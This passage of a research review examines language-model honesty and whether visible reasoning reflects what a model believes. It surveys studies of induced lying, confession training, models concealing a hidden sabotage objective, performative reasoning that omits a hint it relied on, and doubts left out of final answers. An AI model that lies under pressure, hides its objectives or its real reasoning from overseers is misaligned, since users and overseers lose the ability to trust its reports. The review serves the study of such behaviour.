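| Yuan and colleagues | A cost of choosing honesty | More honest choices |
| Feng and colleagues | A wrong suggestion | Less agreement in five of six models |
| Ren and colleagues | A task or role that called for a falsehood | Not tested |
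| Wang and colleagues | Threats, secret roles or changed activations | Not tested |

The advice scenarios and the dilemmas come closest to spontaneous behavior, since neither included an instruction to deceive. MASK and the experiments with QwQ-32B measure induced deception, and sycophancy falls between the two. The favorable results for reasoning therefore come from settings with little or moderate pressure, and it is unclear whether they hold under strong pressure.

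### Rewarding an honest report afterward

Developers can also train a model to admit deception after the fact. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method from OpenAI in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task, and admitting a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the answer. If it did, training would teach the model to hide the shortcut. The confessions rarely missed misbehavior.

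Training models to admit factual errors may also make them more honest in more serious cases. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. They later gave the models a hidden objective in a sabotage task. When questioned, the trained models were more likely to reveal the objective, even when pressured in the prompt to conceal it.

Some models can report their own lies without such training. After the MASK examples, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. When it had clearly lied or been honest, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

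OpenAI's method and Li and colleagues' method both change the model that does the work, which could in theory make it worse at its tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. This protects the model's abilities, but the training cannot make the main answer more honest, so a user who acts on that answer without seeing the report can still be misled.

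## Does visible reasoning show what the model believes and doubts?

If a model's reasoning showed its beliefs, people would have less need for a separate honesty report. Relying on the reasoning this way works only if the model's internal state, written reasoning and final answer agree. In the question about Athens, a model might favor Cleisthenes before it starts writing, write 500 tokens comparing him with Solon, and then answer "Cleisthenes" without mentioning Solon. A reader might infer more doubt from the reasoning than the model had, but would see none in the answer alone.

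### Two ways to measure a belief partway through

Researchers can find out which answer a model favors partway through its reasoning by making it answer at successive points and recording the probability of each option.

They can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each token. They train the probe on many traces whose final answers they know, and it learns to predict the final answer from the activations. In its simplest form, a probe that covers many tokens computes

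$$\text{softmax}\left(W \sum_t a_t h_t\right)$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the activation at token *t*, the weights *a<sub>t</sub>* add up to 1, *W* is a table of learned numbers, and softmax turns the result into probabilities for the options.

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows which answer it would choose if it had to stop there, but even an undecided model would have to choose one. A probe can read the model's activations without interrupting it, but shows only that they contain enough information to predict the answer. The model may not be using that information.

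Results from both tools are also harder to interpret on easy questions. A model nearly always ends up with the right answer to these, so any method that finds the right answer will predict the final one. If a tool predicts the final answer early in the reasoning, that shows the model could already answer the question, but not that it had stopped considering alternatives.

### When the answer is available early

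In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe and forced answers with a reader of the text. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond, which usually requires several steps of reasoning. At successive points in the reasoning, the probe and the forced answer each predicted the model's final answer. The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the text so far and had to name the answer the model had settled on, or reply "N/A" if the text did not show one yet.

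On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the start, and the reader became as accurate only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference between the reader's rate of improvement and that of each of the other two methods. A value near 0 means they improved at similar rates.

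| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is internally confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided. In one example, R1 answered a question with four options about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned one option a probability above 90% before the first reasoning step. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

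The gap at the start is weak evidence of display, though, because the reader has almost no text to judge, while the probe can use everything the model computed as it processed the question. A gap that lasts for many steps is better evidence, but even then the model may be checking a likely answer. Another R1 trace, about the output of a line of Python code, shows why checking can be worthwhile. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% while R1 followed the rules of Python 2. At step 38, R1 turned to the rules of Python 3, which the question was about, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

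Boppana and colleagues also tested whether written changes of mind reflect real doubt. Gemini marked the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. This supports the claim that changes of mind are about twice as common when the model has real doubts, but not the paper's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

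The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This was not true on GPQA Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the written change tended to come before the internal one. Written doubt is therefore some evidence about a response as a whole, but it does not reliably mark when the model's belief changed.

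If much of the reasoning is for show, a developer can cut it. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer. They report that this reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond at similar accuracy. In their more detailed results for R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux reduced token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance. Stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA Diamond reduced it by 50% and also kept 97%. The small loss could come from skipping useful reasoning or from the probe's mistakes.

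### A choice that settles before the text states it

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed decisions more closely in a simple game. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Before each move, it reasoned about which of four directions to take. Okcu and colleagues forced the agent to choose at 98,310 points in its reasoning behind 1,276 moves.

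The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The agent changed its preferred move an average of six times per decision, and the preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the text also stated an explicit choice, the preference settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

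Okcu and colleagues identify the settling point in hindsight, as the earliest point after which the preferred move stays the same. That move may have been only slightly ahead at that point, and later reasoning could still have changed the choice, so the 523-token lead does not mean that the choice was already fixed that early.

Their experiments with edited text show how easily the agent's choice could change. They added a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. If the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, the agent always switched to the suggested move. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The agent also tended to follow reasoning copied from a different decision, even though the grid in its prompt called for another move. These edits show that written reasoning can control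 the agent's choice, but they don't show how often the agent's own later sentences do so.

Editing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the network where a classifier could predict fairly well how decided the agent was. When they pushed the activations there toward a particular move, the agent chose that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push. A different edit might have worked, but the result shows why a classifier's success does not prove that the model uses the information the classifier detects.

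The agent rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a factual mistake. Okcu and colleagues also asked it six questions about its current situation at points throughout its reasoning. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed in only 14 of those cases. Even an accurate statement of belief may not explain what a model does. In three other examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction anyway.

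### Why one trace can contain both deliberation and display

A model can work out an answer in the first half of a trace and restate it in the second, and the balance between working out and restating differs between models. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers models were made to give before and after reasoning on questions of common sense, analysis and science. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed their first answer in 65% of cases. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning themselves changed it in 24%, about as often as ordinary models (25%), but their changes more often led to a right answer.

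An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was only for show, because the model may have considered alternatives and rejected them. Reasoning can also influence the answer without being an honest account of how the model reached it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examined cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In some of the imitating models, the reasoning helped to produce that answer, with confidence in it rising along the way, but the text never mentioned relying on the hint.

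Boppana and colleagues attribute this mixture to the outcome reward. To earn it, a model has to write relevant, mostly correct text, because such text helps it find the answer. The reward does not penalize writing too much or stating the conclusion late. This may also partly explain the confirmatory reflection that Kang and colleagues found after most first answers.

### An attempt to train the display away

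Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to reduce display by changing the reward. They first forced an answer after every step of many traces and found the first step, *c*, at which the forced answer was correct. They count every later step as display. In a trace of *T* steps, the share of display is

$$\frac{T-c}{T-1}$$

If a trace has ten steps and the forced answer is first correct after the fourth, the share is 6/9, or 67%. Parekh and Goyal used these labels to train a probe on the original model's activations. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, an unchanged copy of that model processes each new trace, and the probe scores it. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 only if the average score is below a threshold.

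Suppose four attempts at a question are all correct, but two contain a lot of display. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from this group because the rewards are all equal. With the filter, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the two attempts with less display get an advantage of +1. The other two would get −1, but the method sets this to 0. Training therefore reinforces the attempts with less display without directly discouraging the others.

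Parekh and Goyal trained two small models that imitate DeepSeek-R1, each on two tasks. The table compares ordinary GRPO with the filtered version. The display column shows the share of traces that the probe flagged. For tool use, it instead shows the average share of planning blocks flagged within a trace.

| Task | Test cases | Display | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 500 | 0.6% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 83.0% |
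| Programming | 131 | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% |

The reported reductions in display range from 11% to 100%, but only the reduction in programming, from 35 traces to 10, is clear. The 100% reduction in mathematics is a drop from three traces to none, and the 50% reduction on MMLU-Redux is a drop from eight to four. GPT-4.1, which was not given the probe's scores, also judged the filtered programming traces to be more faithful (73 of 100 compared with 49 of 100). The number of programming problems solved fell from 28 to 24, although the filtered model had reached a higher peak during training.

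A length penalty, by contrast, produced the shortest programming traces but raised the share with display from 26.7% to 37.4%.

The labels may also discourage useful checking, because they depend on the correct answer, which the model does not know while it reasons. If its first forced answer is a lucky guess, all its later work to establish the answer counts as display. A blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. Parekh and Goyal note that their method keeps corrections made before the first right answer, but they acknowledge that a badly chosen target could remove useful uncertainty.

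### Doubt that does not reach the user

Real doubt in the reasoning does not help a user if the answer leaves it out, as happened in AbstentionBench when models noticed missing information and then gave a definite answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for the same failure in 16 models that can process video. Their benchmark has 1,404 pairs of simulated physics problems. In each pair, the model can work out one answer but not the other, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early or the question makes no sense. The main score is

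$$\text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstentions} - \text{false abstentions})$$

Accuracy and the false abstention rate cover the answerable problems, and the correct abstention rate covers the unanswerable ones. A model scores 0 if it always abstains or never abstains. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 0.292.

Probes suggest that the models had information they did not express. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one kind of physics problem and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Shifting the activations along a related direction made the model abstain more or less often, so this information could affect its answers.

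The next table shows how often models abstained on unanswerable problems, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told when to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 34% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 29% | 74% |

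With an ordinary prompt, thinking helped Gemini abstain, but Qwen3-VL Think abstained less often than the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL. When the prompt said when to abstain, Qwen3-VL Think abstained more often than the ordinary version. It therefore seems to have recognized that many problems were unanswerable without treating that as a reason to decline.

Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 cases per model in which the model answered when it should have abstained. In 24% of its cases, Qwen3-VL Think expressed a doubt in its reasoning but left it out of its answer, the highest rate among the thinking models they compared. In the other 76%, the reasoning contained no warning either. Because the sample includes only failures, it does not show how often a written doubt led the model to abstain.

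### More expressions of doubt

Training for reasoning makes written doubt much more common. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label the behavior in 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the benchmark, models trained to reason acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their traces, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models.

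Nyandwi and colleagues measure whether a behavior predicts success by subtracting accuracy without the behavior from accuracy with it. For expressions of uncertainty, the difference was −13.9 points in language models and −16.1 in models that also process images. A useful warning should produce a negative difference. If a model is right 90% of the time when it expresses no doubt and 50% of the time when it does, the difference is −40 points, and a user can learn a lot from the doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues instead treat the negative differences as a sign that training increases the wrong behaviors.

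Qwen3-4B answered 250 mathematics problems eight times each. In its non-thinking version, attempts with expressions of doubt were correct 9.4 percentage points less often than other attempts at the same problem. In its thinking version, there was practically no difference (+0.6 points). Doubt in the thinking version may still show that a problem is hard, but it does not help a user tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one.

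Nyandwi and colleagues would prefer training to reward confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. Language-model traces with well-matched confidence were right 99.6% of the time, while those without it were right 20.0% of the time. However, GPT-4o was given the correct answer before it judged whether the confidence was appropriate. It may have rated confidence as appropriate because the answer was right, so these figures probably overstate how well appropriate confidence predicts a correct answer.

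### Errors that become harder to detect

Software can also look for signs of error that a reader would miss, such as the model assigning a low probability to the words of its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested eight detection methods with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made detection worse in 440 (57%) of 768 combinations of model, data, prompt, method and grading rule.

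On MMLU, reasoning raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4%, but it made the probabilities the model gave to the answer options worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.642. After reasoning, the model gave high probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones, probably in part because it was copying a conclusion it had already written.

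Some of this decline may occur because reasoning corrects the mistakes that were easiest to detect. The remaining mistakes would then be harder to detect even if the signal had not changed. The model also made half as many errors with reasoning, so a user could face fewer undetected errors even with a weaker detector.

SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which has a model judge whether an answer agrees with other sampled answers, got worse in 68 of 96 combinations. EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal states vary over repeated answers, got worse in only 48. In one example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film and wrote that it relied on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0, but repeated sampling still occasionally produced the right title, a sign that the answer was uncertain.

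### How people respond to visible reasoning

Displayed reasoning can affect people even if it doesn't affect the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people ask a chatbot for help with habits or difficult feelings. Some saw a short "thinking" message for five seconds before the advice, which the software generated in the same way for everyone. People described the chatbot as trustworthy and competent when the message emphasized expertise, and as warm and caring when it emphasized emotional support. But *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust when a language model explained its plans.

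Trust in a model's answers is useful only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The table shows how often they accepted the answers.

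| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, and that only seeing arguments for and against an answer improves people's judgment. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw both arguments. People who saw both arguments did accept wrong answers least often, but each percentage comes from only about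 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

The full reasoning misled some readers. Only half of all the answers in the study were right, but people accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning helpful, compared with 35.6% when they did not. They judged more accurately when they did not find it helpful.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants read one model's moral judgment of an illustrated situation, along with its reasoning. In some cases, the researchers had added an error to the reasoning.

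| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Readers caught most contradictions and invented claims, and so trusted the model less, but they usually missed what the reasoning left out. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone cut the odds of readers reporting an error by about 39% but did not change their trust. This estimate includes cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Everyone in the study saw some reasoning, so the results do not show whether readers would have trusted an answer more or less without it.

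People may prefer reasoning formats that are less helpful to them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants six formats, from a bare answer to a plan divided into smaller problems. Participants preferred formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms and to high trust with little willingness to check.

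Even careful readers may misunderstand how the reasoning led to the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) changed the text to measure which earlier step influenced a later one, then asked people to identify that step. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On questions where most participants agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. Someone who spots a doubt in the reasoning may therefore misjudge whether it affected the answer.
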